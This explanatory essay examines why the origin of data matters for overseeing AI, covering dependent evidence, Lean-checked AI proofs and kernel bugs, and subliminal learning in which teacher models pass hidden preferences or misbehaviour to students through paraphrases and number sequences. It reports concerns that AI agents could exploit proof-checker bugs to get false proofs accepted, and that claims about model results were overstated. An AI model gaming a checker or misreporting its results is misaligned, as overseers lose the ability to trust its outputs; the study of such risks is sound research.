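# Why the origin of data matters for oversight even when outputs look identical

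## When evidence depends on where it came from

The provenance of a piece of data is who or what produced it, what it was made from, and how it was selected and changed before it reached the reader. Archivists ask about the provenance of documents, museums about that of paintings, and courts about that of exhibits. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) introduces a standard format for recording provenance on the web and explains that people use provenance to judge something's quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

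Provenance matters for the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) because models now produce a growing share of the material developers use to train, test and supervise other models, and readers often cannot tell that material from human work. Even when nobody can see a difference, the origin sometimes matters. An example from office work shows when it does.

A manager asks two reviewers whether a computer program is sound. Before the reviews, she thinks it is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Each reviewer passes 90% of sound programs and mistakenly passes 20% of flawed ones. The first reviewer reports "no flaw found". This report is 4.5 times as likely for a sound program as for a flawed one (90 divided by 20), so the odds that the program is sound rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%. The second reviewer reports the same. If she read the program herself, the odds rise by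 another factor of 4.5, to 20.25:1, or 95%. If she copied the first report without opening the file, she would have written "no flaw found" whether or not the program was sound, so the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 82%.

Nobody can tell from the second report alone which of the two happened, but the manager's remaining doubt is almost four times as large in one case as in the other.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out the general form of this while asking how a layperson should weigh several experts who agree. The factor that the second report contributes is

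P(second passes it | first passed it, program sound) ÷ P(second passes it | first passed it, program flawed),

where the bar means "given that". For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the follower adds nothing. Goldman's result covers more than blind followers, though. Take someone who goes along with the first expert only 80% of the time, or 40%, but does so equally often whether the claim is true or false. The two probabilities are again equal and cancel. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and the extra opinion is worth nothing however often it departs from the first.

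The manager needs her reviewers to be conditionally independent, which means that, given the truth about a program, one reviewer's error does not make the other's more likely. Honest, separate reviewers will still often agree, because they are reading the same program. With the figures above, a reviewer passes 55% of programs overall, but 77% of those that a colleague has already passed. So agreement alone is not evidence of copying. The second reviewer does not have to work in isolation, either. Goldman allows that someone may start from the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first had not considered, answer them and then agree. That opinion still adds something, because the second expert might have disagreed.

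Independence can also fail between people who have never met. David Hume argued that a report of a miracle is always more likely to come from a liar or a deluded person than from a real miracle. *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* rejects the usual reply, that many witnesses who did not collude ought to change the verdict, on the ground that an absence of collusion does not give the reports the independence the reply needs. Suppose both reviewers took the same course, which never covered a certain kind of flaw, and so they pass the same flawed programs. Their false alarms on sound programs are still independent. If the first reviewer passes a flawed program, the second is now certain to pass it too, whereas the second passes a sound program only 90% of the time. The second pass therefore multiplies the odds that the program is sound by 0.9, which lowers the probability from 82% to 80%.

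### The condition, and what "looks identical" means

Write H for a claim, X for everything that inspecting the data reveals, and O for the data's origin. Origin matters for H, after inspection, when

P(H | X and O) ≠ P(H | X).

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the second reviewer is a copier. If both reports are clean and she knows nothing else, she should put the probability of soundness at 88%. That figure falls to 82% if she learns that the second report was a copy and rises to 95% if she learns that it was a real review, even though the reports themselves are the same in all three cases.

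The condition always concerns a particular claim. Whether the second reviewer copied is relevant to whether the program is sound, but not to how many words her report contains. The condition also depends on how much X includes. If the manager could run the program on every possible input and compare each result with the right one, she would know whether it was sound. The check would then screen off origin, meaning that once she had its result, origin would no longer change the probability of the claim. Machine-checked mathematical proofs come close to this, but most checks do not. If a test covers only half the inputs, the manager still has to rely on the reviewers for the other half, so it matters who reviewed the program.

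Two pieces of data are indistinguishable when a stated test or reader fails to tell them apart, which is weaker than their being identical. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter that resembles it look the same on a screen, but a computer stores them as different numbers, so comparing the files reveals the difference. Telling two sources apart can also depend on the amount of data. Nobody can tell from one toss whether a coin lands heads 50% or 51% of the time. Ten thousand tosses give about 5,000 heads in one case and 5,100 in the other, and chance typically shifts the count by about 50, so the difference begins to be detectable. A reader who looks at generated texts one at a time is like someone judging the coin by single tosses. A claim that two outputs look identical is therefore incomplete without the reader, the test and the amount of data.

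### Effect in training and value as evidence

Much of the data at issue is used to train language models. A language model is a program that uses a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, to compute what is likely to follow a stretch of text. Developers start with an enormous body of text from websites, books and computer code, and adjust the weights step by step so that the model gives the actual continuation a higher probability. The resulting model continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly, so developers train it further on example answers that people write or another model generates. When another model generates the answers, that model is called the teacher and the model in training is called the student. The answers are then synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated rather than data recorded from people or the world.

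Developers also use preference labels, which a rater produces by comparing two answers to the same question and marking the better one. Developers commonly train a separate scoring model on many such labels, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. For some tasks, including many math problems, a program can check the answers directly, and developers reward the correct ones. In other cases, a model called an AI judge scores or compares answers in place of the rater.

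The origin of such data raises two questions that people easily confuse. The first is how the data affects a model. Training uses only the contents of the file, so two identical files, with the same starting weights and settings, produce the same model apart from small numerical variations in the hardware. If two datasets look alike but train a model differently, they differ in some way that readers missed, and knowing their origins can help find the difference.

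Even identical data can be evidence for different conclusions, depending on how they were produced. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), an essay about one-sided argument, illustrated this with a game show in which money is hidden behind one of three doors. The contestant picks the first door, and the host opens the second, which is empty, and offers a switch to the third. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, the third door hides the money two times in three. If the host always opens the second door, regardless of what is behind it, the chance is one in two. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, the third door is certainly empty. The contestant sees the same thing in all three cases. Similarly, a correct answer to an exam question supports one conclusion about a model that worked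 the answer out and another about a model whose training data included the question and its answer.

### Four ways origin can matter

The data may carry a signal that readers do not see. A model might use certain words slightly more often than people do, or arrange numbers in a slightly different pattern, and the difference may be too small to notice in a single text. A model trained on many such texts can still learn the pattern, because training accumulates small regularities. Filtering may not help, since a filter removes only what its designers thought to look for. If the designers know which model produced the texts, they at least know where to start looking.

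Sources may share errors, as the reviewers did when one copied the other and when both had taken the same course. Models resemble each other in ways that people in different offices do not, because developers train them on overlapping text and sometimes on each other's outputs. How much their mistakes overlap has to be measured.

A person or a procedure may have selected which evidence to show. Yudkowsky's essay imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer must say only true things but may leave things out. One true statement is that the box has a blue stamp, which boxes with diamonds bear more often than empty ones. Each such statement is good evidence on its own, but the omissions can mislead the buyer. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a model answers correctly nine times in ten or only one time in ten, and sees ten correct answers. If those were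 the only ten attempts, they favour the better model by about 3.5 billion to one. If the seller made a hundred attempts and would have shown ten correct answers whenever there were at least ten, the worse model would have produced enough more than half the time, so the same ten answers favour the better model by less than two to one.

Identical data can also record different things. If a person compares two answers and chooses A, the label "A" records that person's preference, but if a model makes the choice, the same label records what the model computed. As evidence that people prefer the answer, the person's label is an observation and the model's is at best a prediction, though possibly quite a good one. The model's label may accurately record the model's choice, and the mistake is to treat it as a record of something else, such as a person's preference. When the labels are the same letter,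 inspecting them cannot reveal this mistake even in principle, whereas a better test could find an unseen signal because the signal is in the data.

### Is this the genetic fallacy?

Logic textbooks warn against judging a belief by where it came from and call the error the genetic fallacy. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in the Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021) that most beliefs don't come with a proof, and that where independent justification is missing, learning how a belief arose is often very informative about whether to hold it. The warning still has some force for machine-written text, since a machine's authorship doesn't seem to count against a text that is accurate. Boudry illustrates the fallacy with public smoking bans. Nazi Germany was the first country to pass one, and the tobacco industry later used this against bans elsewhere, but the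 independent evidence that smoking does harm is overwhelming, so the policy's history is irrelevant. Similarly, someone who has the proof that there is no largest prime number is justified in believing it, even if they first came to believe it while drunk, from a wicked teacher, or because they had money riding on it.

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's argument may still be valid, and anyone who can follow it can check, but a liar's testimony deserves little credit. Testimony leaves hearers more exposed because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes, they accept a speaker's word in ordinary conversation without being able to check seriously whether the speaker is reliable or sincere. In an example from Goldman, a driver sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears someone nearby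 describe the make and colour of each passing vehicle. Believing the descriptions is reasonable at first, but the same words stop being good evidence once the driver looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

"No flaw found" is testimony in this sense. If the reviewer had sent a demonstration that the program handles every input correctly, the manager could have checked it, and it would not matter whether the reviewer had copied it. Much of what people receive from AI systems falls in between. A long chain of reasoning may be an argument that a specialist can check, but little better than testimony to everyone else. Even a specialist who finds each step correct relies to some extent on the author not to have left out anything important. So the distinction depends on the reader as well as the text, and a reader who claims to judge the argument and not its source may be overestimating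 how much of the argument she has judged.

Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* draws the same contrast. People cannot evaluate all the lines of play in a chess game themselves, but they trust a move that the computer Deep Blue recommends because they understand the kind of search that produced it. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since established the structure so firmly that the dream no longer affects whether to believe it.

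The textbook warning still holds in part. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that if a reliable process produced a belief, that is a good reason to think it true, but if an unreliable process produced it, that is seldom a reason to think it false, because most unreliable processes are merely haphazard. A magic eight-ball, the toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. A belief's origin is evidence against it only if the process that produced it goes wrong more often than chance, and such processes are rare. The manager who discovers the copying should therefore go back to 82% and no lower, because she has only lost a reason to believe the program sound. Likewise, discovering that a model wrote a label or a criticism does not refute it.

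### Dependent evidence is not always weaker

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) qualifies the simple rule that the reviewers may suggest, that sources which depend on one another are worth less than sources which do not. Its basic example fits the rule. Someone who thinks a storm tomorrow is 50% likely asks two friends, Alex and Jessie, who rely on weather reports that are right 80% of the time. Alex predicts a storm, which raises the probability to 68%. Jessie also predicts one, which raises it to 82% if the friends consulted different reports, but only to 76% if they consulted the same one.

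That 76% is still above 68%, so the second friend's report adds some evidence. The figures are consistent with each friend passing on the forecast correctly 80% of the time, and Jessie's agreement makes it less likely that Alex garbled it. A second report that shares a source with the first is worth less than an independent one, but more than an outright copy, which adds nothing.

Dependence between results can sometimes strengthen the evidence. Pilditch and colleagues discuss Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's analysis of whether to repeat a test with the same instrument or use a different one. Other things equal, two positive results from different instruments give better confirmation. But two positives from the same instrument also suggest that it isn't just producing noise, which can matter more when its reliability is in doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that one instrument in ten works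 perfectly and the rest give a positive 20% of the time at random, independently on each test and regardless of the truth. If the hypothesis starts at 50%, two positives from one instrument raise its probability to 79%, while one positive from each of two instruments raises it to only 71%. If half the instruments work, two instruments give slightly stronger evidence, at 97% compared with 96% for one. Someone who knew only that the results were dependent therefore couldn't tell whether to give them more or less weight.

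In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. At the least, the principle is easy to misapply. If the second reviewer copies only from colleagues whose work she has found to be careful, her copied report is some evidence that the first reviewer is careful and so, indirectly, that the program is sound. Goldman's formula can accommodate this, because she is more likely to go along with the first report when it is right than when it is wrong. But we can't conclude that her report adds nothing just because she copied it, without knowing how she came to copy it.

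The mathematics is also limited at present when the listener never speaks to Alex or Jessie and hears only from Danny, who has spoken to both. Pilditch and colleagues represent this case as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. In Danny's table, he predicts a storm 70% of the time when both friends did, 30% when neither did, and 50% when they disagreed. If Danny predicts a storm, the listener should then put the chance of one at about 57%, whether the friends read one weather report or two. To get a difference, the analyst would have to enter by hand how Danny allows for the overlap, but how much to allow for it is what the analyst wanted to find out. Anyone who reads a summary of several sources, whether written by a person or a model, is in the listener's position.

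Pilditch and colleagues suggest passing on the details of the source. If three neighbours each say that "John saw a bear on Tuesday at ten", the listener knows there was one sighting, but if they say only that "somebody saw a bear", the listener may well count three.

### Can generated output be evidence at all?

*Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, by Khosrowi and Finn, examines whether a model's output can be evidence or is always only a guess that needs evidence from elsewhere. Their example comes from archaeology. An existing system, IberianVoxel, reconstructs broken Iberian pots as three-dimensional models, and archaeologists who assessed its work rated it between good and very good. Khosrowi and Finn imagine a stronger successor, AlphaPot, which is trained on scans of a great many pots and accurately restores damaged ones whose original shape its makers know. AlphaPot then restores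 a pot whose original shape nobody knows, and the question is whether the archaeologist has gained evidence about the pot or only a hypothesis.

Khosrowi and Finn give a cautious answer and a bolder one. The cautious answer borrows from Wendy Parker's work on computer simulation and holds that the output is at least higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence exists. The scans contain regularities that bear on the missing pieces, so the reconstruction is informative to someone who has not seen the scans or could not interpret them. The bolder answer is that such a system may produce what they call synthetic evidence, which is new even to someone who has all the scans but cannot make the inferences the system makes. The obvious objection is that the information was in the scans all along. Their reply relies on the contested view that a pattern comes into existence when something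 capable of inference works it out. Someone who thinks patterns exist in the pots whether or not anyone notices them can accept the cautious answer without the bolder one. In any case, Khosrowi and Finn treat the difference between evidence and hypothesis as a matter of context and do not draw a sharp line between them.

The cautious step is enough for oversight, and it depends entirely on provenance. A plausible shape on a screen becomes useful evidence only because the archaeologist knows which system produced it and knows that the system restored other pots correctly when someone could check. An equally plausible shape from an untested system would lack that support. Because the reconstruction draws on the scanned pots, the archaeologist cannot cite it alongside them as independent evidence of the find's date.

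## Machine-checked proofs, where origin hardly matters

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results from one of its unreleased models, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so nobody should expect a fast algorithm that does it. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) published the first reactions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the paper containing the proof felt like "something written by someone who's on psychedelics", that its citations were often irrelevant, and that nobody could read it without AI help.

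Aaronson added that humans had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs yet. He was still "pretty sure" of this one because it came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also supplied Lean versions of many, but not all, of the other proofs. Because of the certificate, Moshkovitz's complaints are mostly reasons why the paper is hard to learn from, whereas they would otherwise have been good reasons to doubt the theorem.

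### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians and AI models write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean in one formal language. Take the statement "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true". LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains such statements by comparison with ordinary programming, where a function takes inputs of one kind and returns an output of another. A proof of this statement is a function that takes any proof of "P and Q" and returns a proof of "Q and P". Here is the whole proof object, in words:

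Take h, a proof of "P and Q". Return the pair (second part of h, first part of h).

A small program called the kernel then checks the object. Since h proves "P and Q", its second part proves Q and its first part proves P. Pairing them in that order proves "Q and P", as the statement requires, so the kernel accepts the object. If the author had forgotten to swap the two parts, the kernel would have found a proof of P where a proof of Q was required and rejected the object. The kernel checks every step of longer proofs in the same way, even when there are millions of steps.

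People seldom write proof objects by hand. They use tactics, which are programs that search for a proof object and build it. Course notes from MIT classify both tactics and code from language models as "untrusted search". A tactic may be full of bugs and a model's output may be a guess, but the kernel checks only the resulting proof object, which does not include its author's name.

### Why acceptance outweighs the author's record

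Suppose a famous mathematician's claims are true 99 times in 100, and an unreliable source's claims once in 100. A pass from the manager's reviewer again multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.5. Origin still matters a lot after the review, because a claim that passes is 99.8% likely to be true if it came from the mathematician but only 4.3% likely if it came from the unreliable source.

If a checker replaces the reviewer and accepts only one false claim in a million (a rate invented for illustration) and, for simplicity, every true one, the unreliable source's odds go from 1:99 to about 10,100:1, or 99.99%. The mathematician's claim is still more likely to be true, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 98 percentage points to about a hundredth of a point. Acceptance screens off the author in the sense that, once a claim is accepted, knowing who wrote it barely changes the probability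 that it is true. Other checks can be held to the same standard. The kernel meets it because it examines every step and almost never accepts a false claim. The author's record matters much more when a check samples only some of the steps or often passes bad work.

The calculation assumes that the checker errs equally often whoever submits the claim. A source that hunts for bugs in the checker could raise the error rate for its own claims. If the checker accepted one in a thousand of that source's false claims, the source's accepted claims would be only 91% likely to be true.

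### Reading the statement

A reader has to know what the checker accepted before relying on it. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

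That mistake is fairly harmless, because the resulting statement can't be proved. It would be worse if the author had added a condition that no numbers meet. The statement would then be true only because it covered no cases, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of it.

The second big result of the autumn shows what reading a formal statement involves. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, later researchers reduced it to about n^2.371, and many expected the exponent could come down to 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the file containing the formal statement as short and readable. The file defines a program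 as a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each as one step, and requires the outputs to equal the matrix product exactly.

The formal version leaves out division, which OpenAI's paper allows. This makes little difference to the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite fields can avoid division without raising the exponent. But the paper also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n × n matrices, for every n from 2 upwards, and the Lean proof does not cover it. A reader who wants that bound has to rely on the written argument, and so to some extent on its author.

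Reading the statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. For an earlier OpenAI release, in August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read in place of 249 pages. In some fields, though, the statement itself is enormous. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebra. According to Xena Project, about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem means, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. The post adds that the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable up to a point, since a random slip in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

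Sometimes the formal theorem is narrower than the paper's. Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code in October, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any smooth space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is the ordinary sphere. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, and Lean accepted one. The accompanying papers also say there are infinitely many. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that this claim is broader than the theorem in the public build.

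People overstate their own results in the same way. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a test of its website's 26 machine-checked files, run after the Xena Project post. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 of the site's descriptions overstated what the files prove.

A Lean proof of a faithfully stated theorem shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof could still contain an error, because the formal proof may take a different route. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, separate two tasks that people confuse. In the easier one, the theorem is already stated faithfully in Lean, and an AI system looks for any proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, the system has to translate every definition and step of a text without changing its meaning. By their analysis, OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations,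 which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to its written proof.

### Axioms and the kernel

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics rests on three standard axioms: the axiom of choice and two technical rules about equality. An author can add others, including the very theorem in question, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from them. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Both are easy to detect, because a single command prints every axiom behind a theorem. A tool called Comparator also checks that a proof establishes exactly a given statement, using only the three standard axioms.

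An unexpected axiom can have an innocent cause. When Artificial Wasteland moved to a newer release of Lean, the axiom of choice appeared in the printout for eight of its theorems. The theorems' files and meaning had not changed, but Lean had found a different supporting proof in its library.

Bugs in the kernel are harder to rule out. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof, produced with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted the disproof even though the disproof was wrong. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions, and that the false proof placed a malformed expression there. The developers pushed a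 fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote independently in another programming language. Nanoda had a different bug, and Kumar's week-old copy lacked the fix. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the kernel's design. Although the author of a proof hardly matters once a sound kernel accepts it, the origin of the kernels matters a good deal when we count their agreement as separate evidence.

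Discussing the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) considers storing whole proof objects for independent checkers a waste of memory. He knows of no case in which such a checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The Collatz case supports his claim about the history more than his conclusion, because an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof.

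Lean's developers have responded with more checkers and with proofs about the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction if a standard form of set theory is consistent. The AI model Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The AI authorship matters little because Lean's official kernel checked the proof. This still requires some trust in the official kernel, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a second programming language, reasoning that two compilers are very unlikely to share a bug.

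Some people worried that AI agents would look for kernel bugs to avoid writing real proofs, which could make the checker accept more false proofs from those agents. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent try this without being explicitly told to. The official Lean release notes (2026) still recommend Comparator for "possibly dishonest proofs". A suspicious origin is therefore a reason to run a stricter check, but it stops mattering once the proof has passed.

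Somebody also has to run the check, and anyone who hasn't run it themselves is relying on testimony that "the proof is checked in Lean". When Anthropic asked the Xena Project blogger to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code exhausted his computer's memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. On 30 November Maier knew of no independent run of the 9/4 proof. By 5 December the small site Go Check Yourself had rebuilt it, and two separate kernels had accepted it (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026). Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November is 17.4 million lines long. Nobody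 will read all of it, but anyone with a large enough computer can check it.

### Proofs that exist only on paper

Even in mathematics, researchers have to take some results on trust, because no one can personally verify them all. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck". Lance Fortnow's blog post *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, 2025) mentions papers with long, very specialised proofs that few qualified referees are willing to check carefully. Readers of such a paper rely on what they know of the author and the referees.

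More than half of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release had no Lean code. OpenAI has withdrawn three of these because of a sign error, and it warns in its notes, which Fortnow (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Math Collection*, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Those three are less than 1% of the roughly 400 unformalized papers, but the error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the others experts have read closely. SiliconANGLE (2026) also recalls that in October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, when the model had found solutions that others had already published. Readers of the unformalized papers have good reason to consider this record, but it adds almost nothing to an assessment of the Unique Games theorem once the formal statement is right and sound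 kernels have accepted the proof.

### Uses other than belief

A valid proof remains valid however many failed attempts came before it, so selective reporting cannot weaken a theorem. But selective reporting does affect what we can infer about the model from the theorem. Estimating how often OpenAI's model succeeds requires knowing how many problems it tried, and OpenAI published statistics on that with the results.

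Which model wrote the proofs can still matter when a developer uses accepted proofs as synthetic data to train a student model. The developer knows that the theorems are true, but the kernel's verdict does not depend on variable names, comments, or which of many valid routes a proof takes. The student learns from all of these, and the kernel has not tested what else it might pick up from the way the teacher wrote the proofs.

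## Paraphrases that pass on a hidden preference

A student that trains on a teacher's proofs can pick up habits of wording that no proof checker tests. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from data whose content has nothing to do with that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. In their best-known experiment, as later papers describe it, they gave the teacher a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before any question) saying that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed outputs that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original did. They also trained a teacher to behave badly in general, and its numbers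 passed on some of that behaviour even after they removed numbers with negative associations.

Few people read number sequences for meaning, so it is hard to say what a reader has missed in them. Paraphrases are a stricter test because a reader can compare each one with its original. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) asked whether a teacher could pass on a preference by paraphrasing someone else's sentences without changing their meaning.

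### The paraphrase experiment

The AI model Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as "The software update greatly improved system performance." GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, was both teacher and student. The teacher's system prompt described it as loving a particular animal and thinking about that animal all the time. Each request called for a faithful paraphrase of one sentence and included a statement that the teacher's own views were irrelevant. The teacher wrote 15 or 16 paraphrases of each sentence.

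A second model, GPT-4o-mini, scored every paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1. Gisler and colleagues discarded those that scored 0.95 or less, as well as any that contained a word from a list for the relevant animal. The dolphin list included "ocean", "swim" and "fins", and the eagle list even included "sharp" and "powerful". They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano (trained the finished model a little further) on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases from a neutral teacher, which was GPT-4.1 nano with no system prompt. Finally, they asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times.

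In a second version of the experiment, the teacher paraphrased sentences that disparaged the animal it preferred, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The table gives the share of answers that named the animal, with differences calculated from unrounded figures.

| Animal | Sentences | Before fine-tuning | Neutral teacher | Teacher told to love the animal | Difference between teachers (points) |
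|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19.1 |
| Dolphin | Disparaging | 31.8% | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.1 |
| Eagle | Unrelated | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11.1 |
| Eagle | Disparaging | 14.0% | 13.5% | 26.3% | 12.8 |
| Owl | Unrelated | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 3.6 |
| Elephant | Unrelated | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | 2.6 |
| Wolf | Unrelated | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2.1 |

The disparaging sentences passed on the preference about as well as the unrelated ones. The neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same sentences made no significant difference, so the mention of dolphins alone does not explain the effect.

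The teacher might have softened the insults, so Gisler and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, score the paraphrases again. It rejected about 2% of those that the first judge had accepted. Among the rejected paraphrases about dolphins and eagles, the researchers found a few real errors. In one original sentence, ecosystems would gain if dolphin budgets went elsewhere, but in the paraphrase the money went to the dolphins. Only seven dolphin sentences had shifted in this way, or 0.3% of those accepted. Word counts did not reveal an obvious clue either. "Wave" appeared five times in the dolphin teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, in contexts such as sound waves.

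These checks make an ordinary leak of meaning unlikely, but no person checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, except when the authors looked at the flagged sentences. The paraphrases were therefore shown to be indistinguishable only to two AI judges and a word filter, which may miss things a careful human editor would notice. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the owl's could be chance. Earlier trials with dogs and flies, which used a different paraphrasing instruction, failed. The margins of error reflect differences between the 50 questions, so they do not measure how much the results would vary across repeated training runs.

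The neutral teacher is also an imperfect comparison, because it had no system prompt. Data from a teacher with a prompt about eagles might also have made the student name dolphins more often. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, looked for such spillover in several open-weight models. For example, data from a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, each with 30 possible answers, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's own answer came first in the other 222, compared with about 30 expected by chance, so the data do carry information about the particular trait. But someone who tests a student only for the teacher's exact preference may miss a related one.

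### Why a shared starting point matters

Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and student start as the same model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues partly explains why.

Write θ for the student's starting weights and θ + d for the teacher's, where d is a small change. Write f(θ) for the model's outputs on some set of inputs, as a list of numbers. The Jacobian J is a table that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small d, the teacher's outputs are approximately

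f(θ + d) ≈ f(θ) + Jd.

The student trains to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start the student's outputs differ from the teacher's by −Jd, so the gradient of this loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) is −JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. With step size η, the student's weights change by

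s = ηJᵀJd.

The inner product of s with d shows whether the step goes the teacher's way:

d · s = ηdᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The last expression is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. To this approximation, the first step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether the inputs are number sequences, paraphrases or random noise. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect its outputs on those inputs.

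In a model with just two weights, suppose the first weight sets the preference for dolphins and the sum of the two sets the output on a number task. The teacher's first weight is 0.1 higher than the student's, so its number output is also 0.1 higher. The student is trained only on that output. With a step size of 0.5, both of its weights rise by 0.05, which reproduces the teacher's number exactly but also gives the student half the teacher's extra preference for dolphins. A student with a different structure, whose number output is the second weight minus the first, can match the same number by raising the second weight by 0.05 and lowering the first by 0.05, which reduces its preference for dolphins. Without a shared starting point, the preference could rise or fall.

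Even with a shared starting point, a student that moves towards the teacher overall may not move towards it on every trait. The theorem therefore assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through a small training step that reduced some loss. Then d points down the slope of that loss, so to a first approximation, a step that doesn't oppose d can't increase the loss.

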